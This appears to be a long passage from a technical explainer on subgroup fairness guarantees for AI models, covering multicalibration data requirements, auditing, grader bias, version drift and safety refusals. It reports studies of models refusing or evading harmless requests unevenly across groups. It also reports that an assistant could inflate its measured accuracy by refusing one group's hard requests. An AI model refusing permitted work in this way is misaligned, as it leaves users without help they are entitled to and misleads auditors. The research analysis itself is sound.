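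Combinations of traits usually produce far fewer cells than this limit. The Heron promise has 27 subgroups, but its three traits sort users into eight cells. At ε = 0.01 the term is 8 × 10,000 = 80,000, well below a million. The advantage disappears at about seven yes/no traits, which make 128 cells.

But everyone in a cell gets the same score, so the score can't distinguish the right answers a user receives from the wrong ones. To keep some information about which answers are right, the provider could split each cell into ten levels of the assistant's original confidence score. That makes 80 cells and raises the term to 800,000.

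Larger collections of subgroups require relatively few additional examples. The method of Noarov and Roth needs about (1/ε + log|G|)/ε² examples. Ten yes/no traits define 59,049 subgroups, so log|G| is about 11. When ε is 0.01, 1/ε is 100, so covering all the subgroups adds about 11 percent to the total.

That method has to go through the whole collection, which is impossible with 50 traits. An algorithm can instead use a learning method to search for subgroups with miscalibrated scores, but it may need more data. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration with an ERM Oracle* shows that such an algorithm needs about d/ε³ examples, where d measures how complex the collection is. Going through the collection would take about 1/ε³ + d/ε² examples. With d at 100 and ε at 0.01, that is 100 million examples for the search and 2 million for going through the collection. The paper also proves that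 fast algorithms of this kind can't avoid needing the extra data once d is at least about 1/ε.

### Small subgroups count for less

The error measure in these theorems weights each subgroup by its size, as the multiaccuracy formula does. If the scores for a subgroup with 1 percent of cases are off by 0.05, the weighted error is only 0.0005. With ε at 0.01, a subgroup of this size meets the error bound no matter how wrong its scores are.

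To keep its scores from being off by more than 0.05, the provider would have to set ε to 0.0005, which makes the worst-case term ε⁻³ equal to 8 billion. But estimating the subgroup's accuracy to within 5 percentage points takes only about 400 of its members, or roughly 40,000 random examples. The first figure is 200,000 times the second, for two reasons.

One reason multicalibrated scores take so many examples to learn is that they require an estimate at each score level, rather than a single average for the subgroup. With levels of width 0.05, the subgroup has about 20 levels. At 400 responses per level, that makes 8,000 responses, 20 times as many as for a single average. A random sample would have to include about 800,000 cases to contain that many from the subgroup.

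The remaining factor of 10,000 comes from applying the same ε to everyone. The subgroup that contains all users has a size weight of 1, so an error of 0.0005 means scores accurate to within 0.05 percentage points, which is more precision than most providers would want for users in general. They would do better to set a tolerance within each subgroup and sample more people from small subgroups, as in the audits described in the previous section.

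### Weaker and stronger requirements

Multiaccuracy needs fewer examples than multicalibration because it requires scores to be correct only on average over each subgroup, rather than at each score level within it. It takes about log|G|/ε² examples, which is the best possible rate up to logarithmic factors.

*Calibrated Multiaccuracy* (Lu, Noarov and Roth, 2026) studies a compromise that requires multiaccuracy in every subgroup but calibration only for users as a whole. When the number of subgroups grows no faster than a fixed power of 1/ε, meeting these requirements takes about ε^(−5/2) examples if the scores can be random and about ε^(−8/3) if they are fixed. This is one of the rare learning problems in which randomness reduces the number of examples needed.

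The compromise can still mislead a subgroup. In the earlier example, a subgroup's responses scored 0.9 were correct 80 percent of the time, and those scored 0.6 were correct 70 percent of the time. Its average score and its accuracy are both 75 percent, so its scores satisfy multiaccuracy. If a second subgroup of equal size has responses that are correct 100 percent of the time when scored 0.9 and 50 percent of the time when scored 0.6, its scores also satisfy multiaccuracy, and the scores are calibrated over the two subgroups together. Yet people in the first subgroup who trust a score of 0.9 will get wrong responses 20 percent of the time, twice as often as the 10 percent they expect.

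A provider may want to predict more than the chance that a response is correct. With a 10-point rubric, it could report the expected points and how much the points vary. *Sample Complexity of Multicalibration for Multilevel Properties* (Lu, Balasubramanian and colleagues, August 2026) works out how many examples it takes to predict several such properties when each depends on the ones before it.

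Variance predictions can't be multicalibrated on their own. Suppose one subgroup's responses always earn 7 points on a rubric and another's always earn 10. The variance within each subgroup is zero, so a calibrated prediction has to be zero for both. But if the subgroups are the same size, the variance over everyone is 2.25, so a prediction of zero is wrong for the combined group. Predicting the average score as well solves this by separating the responses that earn 7 from those that earn 10.

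The number of examples needed for k linked properties grows as ε^−(k+2). Two properties, such as a quantile and the average outcome beyond it, take about ε⁻⁴ examples. Three properties, such as the average, variance and skewness (a measure of asymmetry) of hospital stays, take about ε⁻⁵. More properties require more examples because each combination of levels needs its own data, and 100 levels for each of two properties make 10,000 combinations. Extending the method from the average to the variance makes no difference when responses score only 1 or 0, because the average then determines the variance.

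These are the main terms, without constants, logarithmic factors or the number of subgroups:

| Requirement | Rate | At ε = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary calibration, or multiaccuracy | ε⁻² | 10,000 |
| Multiaccuracy plus overall calibration, random scores | ε^(−5/2) | 100,000 |
| Multiaccuracy plus overall calibration, fixed scores | ε^(−8/3) | about 215,000 |
| Multicalibration | ε⁻³ | 1,000,000 |
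| Multicalibration, two linked properties | ε⁻⁴ | 100 million |
| Multicalibration, three linked properties | ε⁻⁵ | 10 billion |

### Real data

The upper bounds apply to any assistant and any population, provided the graded examples are independent and come from the same source as future requests. The lower bounds only show that some populations require this much data. A real assistant's accuracy is unlikely to change in hundreds of tiny hidden steps, and its original confidence scores usually contain useful information.

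This fits the finding by Hansen and colleagues that many models need little correction. The researchers let the uncorrected models train on the data reserved for correcting the corrected models, so the practical question is often whether a graded example helps more in training or in correction, which can't be determined from the worst-case rates.

A provider can find out how much data it needs by experiment. It can fit the correction on a quarter, half, and all of its graded examples, each time measuring the error in every important subgroup on fresh data. If the error is still falling when all the examples are used, more would probably help. If it has leveled off well above what chance would produce, the problem is more likely to be the correction method or the list of subgroups than the amount of data. A small subgroup may have too little fresh data to tell these cases apart.

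## Can a guarantee be verified on a deployed assistant?

An auditor can verify a guarantee on a deployed assistant, but only for one version, over a limited period, and with substantial help from the provider. The auditor has to find out which users belong to which subgroup, make sure the grader treats all subgroups alike, and finish before the assistant changes. Partial remedies exist for each problem, but researchers have mostly tested them on simple classifiers or other uses of language models, not on the quality of an assistant's answers to real users.

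### Finding out who the users are

A provider rarely knows whether a user has a degree or speaks English as a second language. A tester can ask volunteers about these traits, infer them from other data, or simulate the users.

Volunteers usually know their own traits, but they may differ from people who don't volunteer. They also have to let the tester link facts such as their ethnicity to private conversations, which may be about debts or a divorce. The privacy risk grows with the number of traits, because a combination of ten may fit only one user. A survey technique called randomized response offers some protection. For each yes/no question, the volunteer's device sends the opposite of the true answer 20 percent of the time. Nobody can tell whether a particular answer is true, but the tester knows how often answers are false and can correct the result for the whole group.

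Inferring traits takes no effort from users, but it means guessing things they never chose to reveal. OpenAI already does this for age, and its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes stricter safety rules for users "known or predicted to be under 18". *Observing Context Improves Disparity Estimation when Race is Unobserved* (2024) explains that the usual way to measure a gap with inferred traits is to compare the predicted groups and hope the result is close to the true gap.

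Wrong labels mix the groups together. Suppose native and non-native speakers are equally common, and native speakers get acceptable responses 90 percent of the time and non-native speakers 80 percent. If labels are right 80 percent of the time for both groups, and the errors have nothing to do with quality, the measured rates are

labeled native: 0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × 80 = 88 percent

labeled non-native: 0.8 × 80 + 0.2 × 90 = 82 percent.

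Wrong labels of this kind multiply the gap by 1 − α − β, where α and β are the shares of each labeled group that really belong to the other. Here the factor is 1 − 0.2 − 0.2 = 0.6, so the true gap of 10 points appears as 6. *Noise-tolerant fair classification* (2019) tightens the fairness tolerance by the same factor, so a provider that promised a gap of at most 5 points would have to show a gap of at most 3 between the labeled groups. The tester also needs about 2.8 times as many answers (1/0.6²) to detect the smaller gap.

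Errors in group labels shrink measured gaps more for intersections than for single groups. In the four-cell example from the first section, accuracy was 90 percent in two cells and 70 percent in the other two. If the labels for language and education are each right 80 percent of the time, with independent errors, the measured figures are 83.6 and 76.4 percent, so the measured gap is about 7 points instead of 20.

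Labeling errors can also exaggerate a gap if they are related to quality. Suppose software infers people's first language from how well they write, and better writing gets better responses. The software mistakes a fifth of non-native speakers for native speakers. They write well and get acceptable responses 90 percent of the time, while the other non-native speakers get them 77.5 percent of the time. It also mistakes a fifth of native speakers for non-native speakers. They get acceptable responses 78 percent of the time, while the other native speakers get them 93 percent of the time. The true averages are still 90 percent for native speakers and 80 percent for non-native speakers, and the labels are still right 80 percent of the time, but the groups as labeled average 92.4 and 77.6 percent. The measured gap is almost 15 points instead of 10. *Fairness Under Unawareness* (2018) cites findings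 that BISG, a method that estimates race from surname and address, appears to overestimate real disparities.

A tester who knows the labels' error rates can correct the distortion. *Weak Proxies are Sufficient and Preferable for Fairness with Missing Sensitive Attributes* (2022) derives a formula for the true disparity from the measured one, the sizes of the true and labeled groups, and the labels' error rates for each outcome. To use it on an assistant, a tester would need separate error rates for acceptable and unacceptable responses. Another approach uses probabilities instead of firm labels, so someone with a 60 percent chance of being a non-native speaker counts as 0.6 of one. According to *Measuring Fairness Under Unawareness of Sensitive Attributes* (2021), this reduces the exaggeration if the probabilities are well calibrated. The paper also raises the possibility of estimating gaps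 between groups reliably while guaranteeing each person's privacy.

Testing with simulated users avoids privacy risks, and the tester knows their traits exactly. But the results depend heavily on the cue used to signal identity and don't show what real members of a group ask, so a guarantee about real users needs data from real users. A reasonable compromise is to infer traits for a large sample of users and ask a few hundred volunteers for theirs. Comparing the volunteers' answers with their inferred traits gives an estimate of the error rates, though it will be less accurate if the volunteers aren't typical users.

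### Checking the grader

Suppose an assistant gives acceptable responses 85 percent of the time to each of two groups, and a model grades the responses. For group A, the grader accepts 95 percent of the good responses and 10 percent of the bad ones, so the measured rate is 0.95 × 85 + 0.10 × 15 = 82.25 percent. Group B's responses are in a dialect that the grader handles poorly, so it accepts only 85 percent of the good ones and still accepts 10 percent of the bad ones. The measured rate for group B is 73.75 percent, so the grader has created a gap of 8.5 points.

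Grading errors can also hide a gap between groups. If group B's true rate is 75 percent, and the grader accepts 95 percent of that group's good responses and 44 percent of its bad ones, both groups score 82.25 percent. Grading more responses would not reveal the gap, because the error doesn't come from chance.

There is evidence that model graders treat texts unequally. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) cites several studies in which they gave lower scores to text in languages with little training data. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) measured how susceptible graders are to 12 biases. OpenAI's o4-mini scored 12.3 percent overall (lower is better), but 18.9 for gender and 25.5 for race. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 10.3 for gender and 12.7 for race. Both models date from 2025, so newer graders may do better.

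One remedy is to multicalibrate the grader. *A CallM Judge Is a Better Judge* (2026) does this for graders that read two answers to the same prompt and estimate how likely a person is to prefer the first. Such graders tend to favor answers based on their position, their length, or whether a model from the grader's own family wrote them. Each bias makes the grader's confidence wrong in an identifiable group of comparisons, such as those where the first answer is much longer.

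The method turns both answers into lists of numbers that represent their content, takes the difference between the lists and compresses it. It then feeds the result and the grader's original confidence into MCGrad, the correction method from Meta described earlier. MCGrad learns from comparisons that people have already judged, without anyone having to specify which biases to look for.

The researchers tested the method on five datasets, ranging from 709 to about 74,000 comparisons, with Muse-Glimmer-30B, an open model from Meta, as the grader. The method cut the worst group's calibration error by a median of 64 percent for position, 60 percent for length and 46 percent for model family, compared with 36, 22 and 31 percent for the best rival methods. It also raised the grader's agreement with people by an average of 4.6 percentage points. Specifying which groups to protect cut the error for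 length by another 32 percent on average.

The paper also proves that naming a group removes one source of bias. This bias can remain, even after perfect correction on everything else, if the numbers that represent the answers lose information about both the group and the grader's mistakes. In the worst case, it is inversely proportional to the group's size, so a loss that causes a 1-point error in a group that makes up half of all comparisons could cause a 50-point error in a group that makes up 1 percent.

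These results are encouraging, but the groups were types of answer rather than types of user. To protect non-native speakers, a provider would need to identify them and collect human judgments of the responses they receive. The corrected scores, like any multicalibrated scores, would also reflect any prejudice that the human judges share. The researchers report no strong evidence of miscalibration in 12 of 14 combinations of dataset and bias, but they counted evidence as strong only if the p-value was below 0.00001. On the smallest dataset, the position error was still about 13 percent and passed because there was too little data to rule out chance.

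Removing the influence of a suspicious feature is riskier. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) corrected a grader for its preference for long texts. On a set of news summaries where people also preferred longer ones, the correction lowered the grader's success rate at finding the best summaries from 0.52 to 0.43. An assistant's longer answer may likewise be better, for example because it includes a warning about side effects.

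Another approach leaves the grader alone and corrects the final figure. Prediction-powered inference, which *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) describes as a growing part of AI evaluation, combines a few human grades with many automatic ones. In its simplest form,

estimate = average automatic grade + average of (human grade − automatic grade),

where the first average covers all responses and the second covers a random sample that people graded too. Suppose a model accepts 82 percent of 10,000 responses to a subgroup. Doctors grade 400 of them and accept 87 percent, while the model accepted 81 percent of the same 400. The correction is 6 points, so the estimate is 88 percent. This removes the grader's average bias in the subgroup, whatever caused it.

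How much human effort automatic grading saves depends on how well the grader agrees with people. In *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026), GPT-5.2 agreed with human preferences between chatbots 68.34 percent of the time. If the model and the people each choose the first answer about half the time, the correlation is about 0.37. Even with unlimited automatic grades and the best possible weighting, 100 human grades would be only as informative as about 116 without the model. The simple formula above would do worse than ignoring the model, so a refined version, PPI++, adjusts how much weight the automatic grades get. Agreement should be higher when the grader has an answer key or a good rubric.

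The human grades must also come from every subgroup. In the example of groups A and B, which have equal true rates, the average correction over both groups is 7 points, and adding it to both scores leaves the false gap of 8.5 points unchanged. Replacing missing human grades with assumptions can also be dangerous. *Reliable fairness auditing with semi-supervised inference* (2025) warns that an earlier method could give very precise but biased results for subgroups when its assumptions failed, and proposes a method that doesn't need those assumptions.

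### Keeping up with changes

Statistical methods for auditing usually assume that the system stays the same. For instance, *Targeted Learning for Inference on Data Fairness* (2025) describes a technique by Cherian and Candès that lets an auditor flag poor performance or certify acceptable performance across many subgroups at once, but only for a fixed model.

Facchini (2026), in *Auditing a Moving Target*, tested how long such results last. Facchini asked language models whether to invest in a startup, and how much, based on a pitch and a short founder profile. The pitch stayed the same while the founder's name and university varied. Each test of a model used 36 names and 5,400 calls. The tests ran first in September 2025 and again in September and October 2026.

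Of the four models in the first round, only GPT-4.1 was still available under the same name and through the same route a year later. In 2025, it offered founders from elite universities 0.47 standard deviations more money. In 2026, the difference was 0.37. An advantage for French names over White American ones fell from 0.30 to zero. The overall pattern across nine such effects changed (joint test, p = 0.005), but no single change remained significant after the strictest correction. When Facchini repeated the experiment five weeks later, GPT-4.1 showed no detectable change, but Claude Fable 5.1's preference for elite universities rose from 0.71 to 0.88.

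Replacement models differed more clearly from their predecessors. DeepSeek's old model funded elite founders 7 percentage points more often than others, and its new one funded them 33 points more often. Among founders who got money, the elite advantage fell from about €30,000 to €9,000, so an auditor who checked only the amounts would have reported an improvement. Yet every model favored elite founders in every round on the original pitch, which suggests that a bias can keep its direction even when its size changes a lot.

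The study concerns investment decisions, and an elite degree might be a legitimate reason to invest, but it still shows that a measured gap can go out of date without any change in the model's name. Providers' stated notice periods for withdrawing models ranged from none to six months. In both cases that Facchini could check, the provider had promised six months and gave three. Google redirected requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash to version 3.8 and announced this in its changelog, but the responses didn't indicate the change. By contrast, New York City accepts a bias audit of a hiring tool as evidence for up to a year. Facchini recommends repeating the audit whenever the model changes and recording in every response which version produced it.

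Ajarra and Basu (2026), in *Auditing Fairness under Model Updates*, ask whether one audit can cover future versions. The owner tells the auditor which models it might switch to, and the auditor looks for those that preserve the audited property. Their main example is the gap between two groups' approval rates. For a finite list of N candidate models, they prove that an auditor needs at most about

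(18/ε²) × log(8N/δ)

labeled examples to find one that preserves the gap to within ε, with a probability of error of at most δ. With ε and δ both 0.05, that is about 48,000 examples for five candidates and 86,000 for 1,000, so a longer list adds relatively little. But if the possible updates are so varied that they could produce any pattern of decisions on any number of cases, they prove that no number of examples is enough.

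In their experiments, a small neural network or a random forest replaced a logistic regression. With 1,000 examples, the error in the estimated gap was 2.3 percentage points on data about criminal defendants and 0.8 on data about students. They leave language models to future work. Nobody can list in advance what a newly trained assistant might do. Even if the gap stays the same, quality could fall for both groups.

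In a simpler version of the idea, the provider can have the auditor replay the same questions on each new model before release. The auditor already knows the traits of the people who asked them, so most of the work is grading. The questions must stay secret, or the provider could train on them.

Replaying old questions doesn't detect changes in what people ask. In the earlier tax example, if questions about seasonal farm work rise from 10 to 30 percent of a group's questions, accuracy for that group falls from 91.5 to 84.5 percent with no change in the model.

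Continuous monitoring can detect both kinds of change. *KAISEN* (2026) applies CUSUM, a method for detecting shifts in a stream of data, to subgroup gaps in medical risk models. To use it on an assistant with a normal failure rate of 10 percent, a tester could keep a running total for each subgroup. Each bad response adds 0.85 and each good one subtracts 0.15, but the total never goes below zero. An alarm sounds when the total passes 5. If the failure rate doubles to 20 percent, the alarm comes after about 80 graded responses on average, while false alarms are usually a few thousand responses apart. If a subgroup makes up 1 percent of users, getting 80 responses from it takes about 8,000 across all users. *KAISEN* describes its own test as an initial probe, well short of a validated tool.

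### Who can test what

The people with the strongest reasons to check a guarantee usually have the least access:

| | Provider | Regulator | Outside researcher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real requests and responses | Has them, within privacy rules | Needs legal power to demand them | Only what volunteers share |
| Users' traits | Can survey or infer | Can order a survey, if the law allows | Volunteers or simulated users |
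| Confidence scores | Has them | Needs the provider to hand them over | Only if the provider publishes them |
| Exact version and filters | Knows them | Can require a record, if the law allows | Often only a model name |

An outside researcher can therefore test a guarantee about identity swaps fairly well, but usually can't verify a guarantee of minimum quality for real users. Checking multicalibration requires access to the assistant's scores.

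*Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access* (Pitsiorlas, Sourla and Kountouris, 2026) examines how much an auditor's level of access matters for systems that make yes/no decisions. The auditor submits one case at a time and checks whether the results so far fit better with a gap between groups that is above the tolerance or below it. The audit stops when the evidence is strong enough or the budget runs out. Depending on the level of access, the auditor sees only the decisions, the scores as well, or the raw numbers behind the scores. More access made some audits of approval rates much shorter, but it helped less when the audit covered only people who deserved approval. When the true gap was close to the tolerance, audits often ended without a verdict. The scores also measure something slightly different from the decisions, so an audit that uses them can finish sooner but answer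 a different question from one based on decisions.

Access also affects how easily a provider could cheat. If the provider chooses the sample, it can leave out bad responses. If the auditor submits questions from recognizable accounts, the provider could give those accounts a better model. A regulator could prevent both by randomly sampling stored conversations, although that requires access to private messages.

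*Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI* (2025) argues that, as a more modest first step, providers and companies that build on their models should have to gather and disclose information rather than meet a fixed standard of fairness.

Developers already disclose some information in system cards, the reports they publish with new models. Anthropic's September *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 covers political even-handedness, election integrity and a standard test of stereotypes about people described in questions. It also reports results on two multilingual tests and acknowledges that "output quality varies by language". Only the language results are directly relevant to whether an assistant serves some users less well than others.

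OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra, also from September, reports separate results for users under 18 in six areas, including self-harm and eating disorders. Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol in all six. But the tests measure how well the model follows special rules for teenagers on deliberately difficult cases, so they don't show whether teenagers get answers as good as those adults get.

The tests reported in the cards also don't always cover the system people use. Anthropic ran its standard safety tests on Mythos 5.1, while the public gets Fable 5.1, the same model with extra filters that block some harmless requests. OpenAI ran its main safety benchmarks without the safeguards that surround the model in ChatGPT. Even a developer with full access can also report wrong figures. Nineteen days after publishing Astra's card, OpenAI corrected the model's results on HealthBench, a medical test, because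 the original evaluation had been misconfigured.

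## How do subgroup guarantees trade off against safety refusals?

Any assistant that refuses harmful requests also refuses some safe ones, and the rate of these false refusals is rarely equal across groups. A provider can equalize the rates, but if its filter separates safe from harmful requests less reliably in one group, the assistant will then answer more of that group's harmful requests. Calibrated estimates of harm make the treatment of different groups fairer, and partial answers make false refusals do less harm to users, but neither removes this tradeoff.

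Evidence on uneven refusals is easy to misread because "group" can mean the users, a role the model has to play, or the people a request is about.

### Refusals that depend on who is asking

In *Dialect vs Demographics*, the comparison of stated identity with dialect mentioned earlier, the groups are users. Two small open-weight models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen3-VL 8B, had to complete 2,219 unfinished sentences from Wikipedia about gender, race, religion and politics. Each sentence came with six versions of the instruction. In three, the user claimed to be a Black, White or Singaporean man who worked in sales. The other three described no identity and were written in African American English, Singaporean English or standard English. The models produced more than 24,000 responses.

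Qwen never refused, so the findings about refusals come only from Gemma. Compared with the user who claimed to be White, Gemma refused the user who claimed to be Black 7.5 percentage points more often and the Singaporean user 1.8 points less often.

"Refusal" here means any response that failed to complete the sentence. Of the 1,743 such responses, only 38 declined on policy grounds. The others were evasions, such as asking for the full text. A user can get past an evasion by trying again, and half a sentence may have been an unclear prompt. But the extra work fell more heavily on the Black user, since Gemma evaded more than a quarter of that user's requests and about a fifth of those from the other two users who described themselves.

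Refusals were much rarer in the dialect versions, so the paper also calls dialect a "jailbreak", meaning a way around a model's safeguards. However, the drop seems to have come from leaving out users' descriptions of themselves rather than from the dialect. Among users who did not describe themselves, Gemma evaded 116 requests in African American English and 95 in standard English. Only Singaporean English, with 16, had fewer evasions than standard English, and the study tested just one wording of the instruction in each dialect.

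### Refusals that depend on a role or a subject

In *No for Some, Yes for Others*, Plaza-del-Arco, Röttger and colleagues (2025) asked 16 open-weight models to label texts as a certain kind of person would, such as a Muslim or a transgender woman. They used 15 of these roles and three tasks: judging whether one sentence follows from another, how polite a text is, and how offensive it is. They counted every refusal as false because labeling a text is harmless.

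On average, the models refused 1.4 percent of the logic questions, 5.6 percent of the politeness questions and 14.7 percent of the offensiveness questions. The choice of model affected refusal rates most, followed by the task, the role and the wording of the question. Llama 2 13B refused 87 percent of the offensiveness questions, while Qwen2.5 32B refused none. Newer versions of Llama and Qwen refused less than older ones, but Gemma 2 9B refused 13 percent of the offensiveness questions, up from 0.2 percent for the earlier Gemma 7B.

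Models refused most often when assigned the role of a Black person (14.7 percent on average), followed by a White person (12.3 percent), and less than 5 percent of the time for a man or a woman. Since a White person came second, the mention of race probably mattered more than the group's place in society. Some of these refusals may not be mistakes, since a model has a fair reason not to guess what all Black people find offensive. The refusals are also weak evidence of how the models treat Black users. Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues suspect that earlier studies overestimated the effect of roles.

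In the next study, the groups are the people a request is about, and the requests are harmful and should be refused, so a low refusal rate means weaker protection from abuse rather than better service. Khorramrouz and Levy (2025), in *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models*, took 800 requests for demeaning content, inserted each of 41 groups as the target, and sent them to GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 70B. The models were most likely to refuse when the targets were transgender people, Mexicans or Jews, and least likely when they were men, women, Americans, Canadians, French people or Taoists. However, GPT-4o's differences by gender could have been due to chance.

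Khorramrouz and Levy also tested 24 intersectional groups. When they combined a group that the models often protected with one that they rarely protected, the models refused about as often as they did for the more protected group alone. Combining two highly protected groups usually gave a refusal rate between the two. GPT-4o protected some combinations that included transgender people more than transgender people in general. Mostly, though, the single-trait rates predicted the combined rates reasonably well. But in the study of invented biographies, Claude refused less educated foreign users about three times as often as the separate traits predicted.

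Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, also studied the people discussed, but with both safe and harmful requests. They collected more than 7 million responses from 21 open-weight models. These are some of the results on one test of borderline requests:

| Model | Safe requests refused | Harmful responses to harmful requests |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.8% | 0.2% |
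| Llama 3 8B | 11.1% | 0.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 7B | 0.3% | 29.7% |
| Airavata 7B | 40.7% | 11.7% |

Across all the models, the rate of refusing safe requests and the rate of producing harmful content were almost uncorrelated (−0.03). Qwen did well on both measures, and Airavata, an Indian model, did badly on both. Some models therefore tell safe from harmful requests much better than others, but making a given model less cautious may still lead it to produce more harmful content.

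Refusals of safe requests also varied with the group mentioned. On a test of statements about social groups, Llama 3.1 8B refused 8.6 percent of harmless prompts overall, but 16.3 percent of those about Jewish people and 11.5 percent of those about Latinos. The paper concludes that models protect disabled people less well than racial and religious groups. Its figures clearly support this only for Airavata, which gave harmful responses to 9.0 percent of the hostile prompts about mental disability and to between 2.6 and 5.7 percent of those about each of the other groups. For DeepSeek-R1 7B, the rate of harmful responses was lowest for prompts about mental disability.

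The study used two models as graders, and they agreed far more about refusals than about harm. Their estimates of how often each model refused safe requests had a correlation of 0.99, compared with only 0.36 for their estimates of harmful responses. One grader put Llama 3.1 8B's rate of harmful responses at 0.11 percent and the other at 1.12 percent. One of the researchers read 50 responses on which the graders had disagreed, and reported siding with one grader 47 times and the other 41 times. Those figures can't both be right, because they add up to more than 50. An auditor can therefore check a limit on false refusals fairly easily, but whether a model meets a limit on harmful answers depends heavily on the choice of grader.

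### Counting refusals in a guarantee

For safe requests, the effect of refusals on quality is simple to calculate:

share answered correctly = share answered × accuracy when answering.

In the study of invented biographies, Claude refused about 11 percent of questions from less educated foreign users and 3.6 percent when it was given no biography. If 90 percent of its answers were correct in both cases, the less educated foreign users would get correct answers to about 80 percent of their questions (0.89 × 90), compared with about 87 percent without a biography. Refusals alone would create a gap of nearly 7 points.

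A guarantee that covers only answered requests would not account for this gap. A provider could even meet such a guarantee by refusing one group's hard requests. Suppose the assistant correctly answers 97 percent of a group's 700 easy requests and 60 percent of its 300 hard ones. Refusing all the hard ones raises accuracy on answered requests from 86 to 97 percent, but reduces the group's correct answers from 859 to 679.

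The Heron promise prevents this by counting every false refusal as a failure. But it also has to define what counts as a refusal. In *Dialect vs Demographics*, a tester who counted only explicit policy refusals would have found 38 failures instead of 1,743.

A provider needs to score harmful and safe requests separately. Suppose an assistant gives acceptable answers to 80 percent of safe requests from each of two groups and correctly refuses every harmful request. If the first group sends no harmful requests and 10 percent of the second group's are harmful, their overall scores are 80 and 82 percent. The second group scores higher only because some of its requests are harmful, and the assistant handles all of those correctly. A provider can avoid this distortion by reporting, for each subgroup, the share of safe requests that get an acceptable answer and the share of harmful requests that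 the assistant answers. Both figures are necessary, because an assistant that never refuses has no false refusals but also answers every harmful request.

### One threshold for two groups

A filter that stops harmful requests equally well in two groups can still refuse safe requests more often in one of them. In a hypothetical example, two groups each send 10,000 requests, of which 100 are harmful. The filter scores each request by how dangerous it looks, and the assistant refuses everything above a single threshold. This stops 90 of the 100 harmful requests in each group, but the assistant also wrongly refuses 2 percent of the first group's safe requests, or 198, and 8 percent of the second group's, or 792. The second group might be nurses, who have good reasons to ask about overdoses and poisons.

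The provider could raise the threshold for nurses until they too lose only 2 percent of their safe requests. How many more harmful requests the assistant would then answer depends on how the filter's numbers are distributed. If the numbers for safe and for harmful requests follow bell curves of equal width, it would answer 26 of the nurses' 100 harmful requests, up from 10.

It could instead lower the first group's threshold until the assistant refuses 8 percent of that group's safe requests too. Unlike pure levelling down, this would do some good, because the assistant would stop 97 of the group's harmful requests instead of 90. But it would also refuse almost 600 more safe ones, which is a lot for stopping seven more harmful requests.

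Equalizing false refusal rates across groups can mean raising the threshold for refusing one group's requests. Its members then get fewer false refusals, but the assistant also answers more harmful requests. Answering requests for help with fraud mostly hurts other people, while answering dangerous requests about self-harm puts the group's own members at risk.

Separate thresholds also work badly when groups overlap, since a nurse who is also a non-native speaker might fall under two of them.

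### What a calibrated harm score fixes

Part of the unfairness in this example comes from poor calibration. At the shared threshold, a request from the first group has a 3.5 percent chance of being harmful, while one from a nurse has a 1.2 percent chance. The assistant therefore starts refusing nurses' requests at about a third of the risk at which it starts refusing the first group's.

A multicalibrated harm score, which estimates the probability that a request is harmful, would correct this. The provider can then use one threshold of 3.5 percent for everyone, including people who belong to several groups. These are the results in the example:

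| | Safe requests refused | Harmful requests answered (of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| First group | 2% | 10 |
| Nurses, original filter | 8% | 10 |
| Nurses, false refusals equal to the first group's | 2% | 26 |
| Nurses, calibrated harm score | 3.4% | 19 |

A threshold of 3.5 percent makes sense if answering one harmful request is as bad as refusing about 27 safe ones. With mistakes weighted that way, the total for nurses is about 1,070 with the original filter, 920 with equal false refusals and 870 with the calibrated score. The calibrated score is the best of the three, but nurses still do worse than the first group in both columns. Their safe and harmful requests are harder to tell apart, and calibration doesn't add the information needed to separate them. The provider would need a better filter, or a way for nurses to show why they are asking.

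The share of refused requests that are harmful also still differs between the groups, at 31 percent for the first group and only 19 percent for the nurses. Predictive parity means that these shares are equal. Chouldechova (2017) points out in *Fair prediction with disparate impact* that calibrated scores can fail to achieve predictive parity, because it depends on how each group's scores are distributed above the threshold.

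### What no harm score can do

In the example, harmful requests were equally common in both groups. When they aren't, no imperfect harm score can be fair in every sense. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan proved this in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016), during a dispute over COMPAS, a tool American courts use to predict whether defendants will reoffend. Critics showed that COMPAS wrongly labeled Black defendants high-risk more often than white defendants. Defenders replied that its scores were equally well calibrated for both groups.

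Applied to refusals, their theorem concerns three conditions:

- Harm scores are calibrated within each group.
- Safe requests have the same average score in both groups.
- Harmful requests have the same average score in both groups.

All three can hold only if the filter is perfect or the groups send the same share of harmful requests. A short calculation shows why. Let p be the share of a group's requests that are harmful, a the average score of its harmful requests and b the average score of its safe ones. If the scores are calibrated, their average over the whole group must equal p:

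p × a + (1 − p) × b = p, which can be rearranged as b/(1 − a) = p/(1 − p).

If a and b are the same for both groups, the left side of the second equation is the same, so p must be too. The only exception is a perfect filter, with a = 1 and b = 0, where the left side is undefined. Kleinberg and colleagues also prove that scores can nearly meet all three conditions only if the filter is nearly perfect or the groups have nearly equal shares of harmful requests.

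Chouldechova found a similar result for yes/no decisions. In terms of refusals, her formula is

false refusal rate = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × share of harmful requests refused,

where PPV is the share of refused requests that really are harmful. Suppose PPV is 50 percent in two groups and the assistant refuses 90 percent of harmful requests from each. If 2 percent of the first group's requests are harmful and 10 percent of the second's, the false refusal rates have to be 1.8 and 10 percent. The provider can make these rates equal only by changing PPV or by catching a different share of harmful requests in one group.

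In the COMPAS data that Chouldechova analyzed, 51 percent of Black defendants and 39 percent of white defendants reoffended. Harmful requests are probably much rarer than that in most groups of users, which can make the conflict smaller. If 0.5 percent of one group's requests and 1 percent of another's are harmful, and the other figures are unchanged, the false refusal rates are 0.5 and 0.9 percent. A cautious filter widens the gap again. If only 10 percent of the requests it refuses are harmful, the rates are 4 and 8 percent.

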